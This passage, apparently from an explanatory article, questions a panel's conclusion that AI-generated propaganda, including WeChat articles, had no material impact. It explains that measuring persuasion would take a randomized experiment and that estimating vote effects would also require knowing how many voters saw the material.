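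The panel's conclusion that nothing had a material impact is also a judgement. Its members considered how far each incident reached, how credible it was and how long it lasted, but did not test whether anyone changed their mind. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see AI-made propaganda, human-made propaganda or neither, and then compare their opinions. This would show how persuasive a text is to people who read it. To estimate how many votes it changed, researchers would also need to know how many voters saw it, which even the task force could not establish for the WeChat articles.
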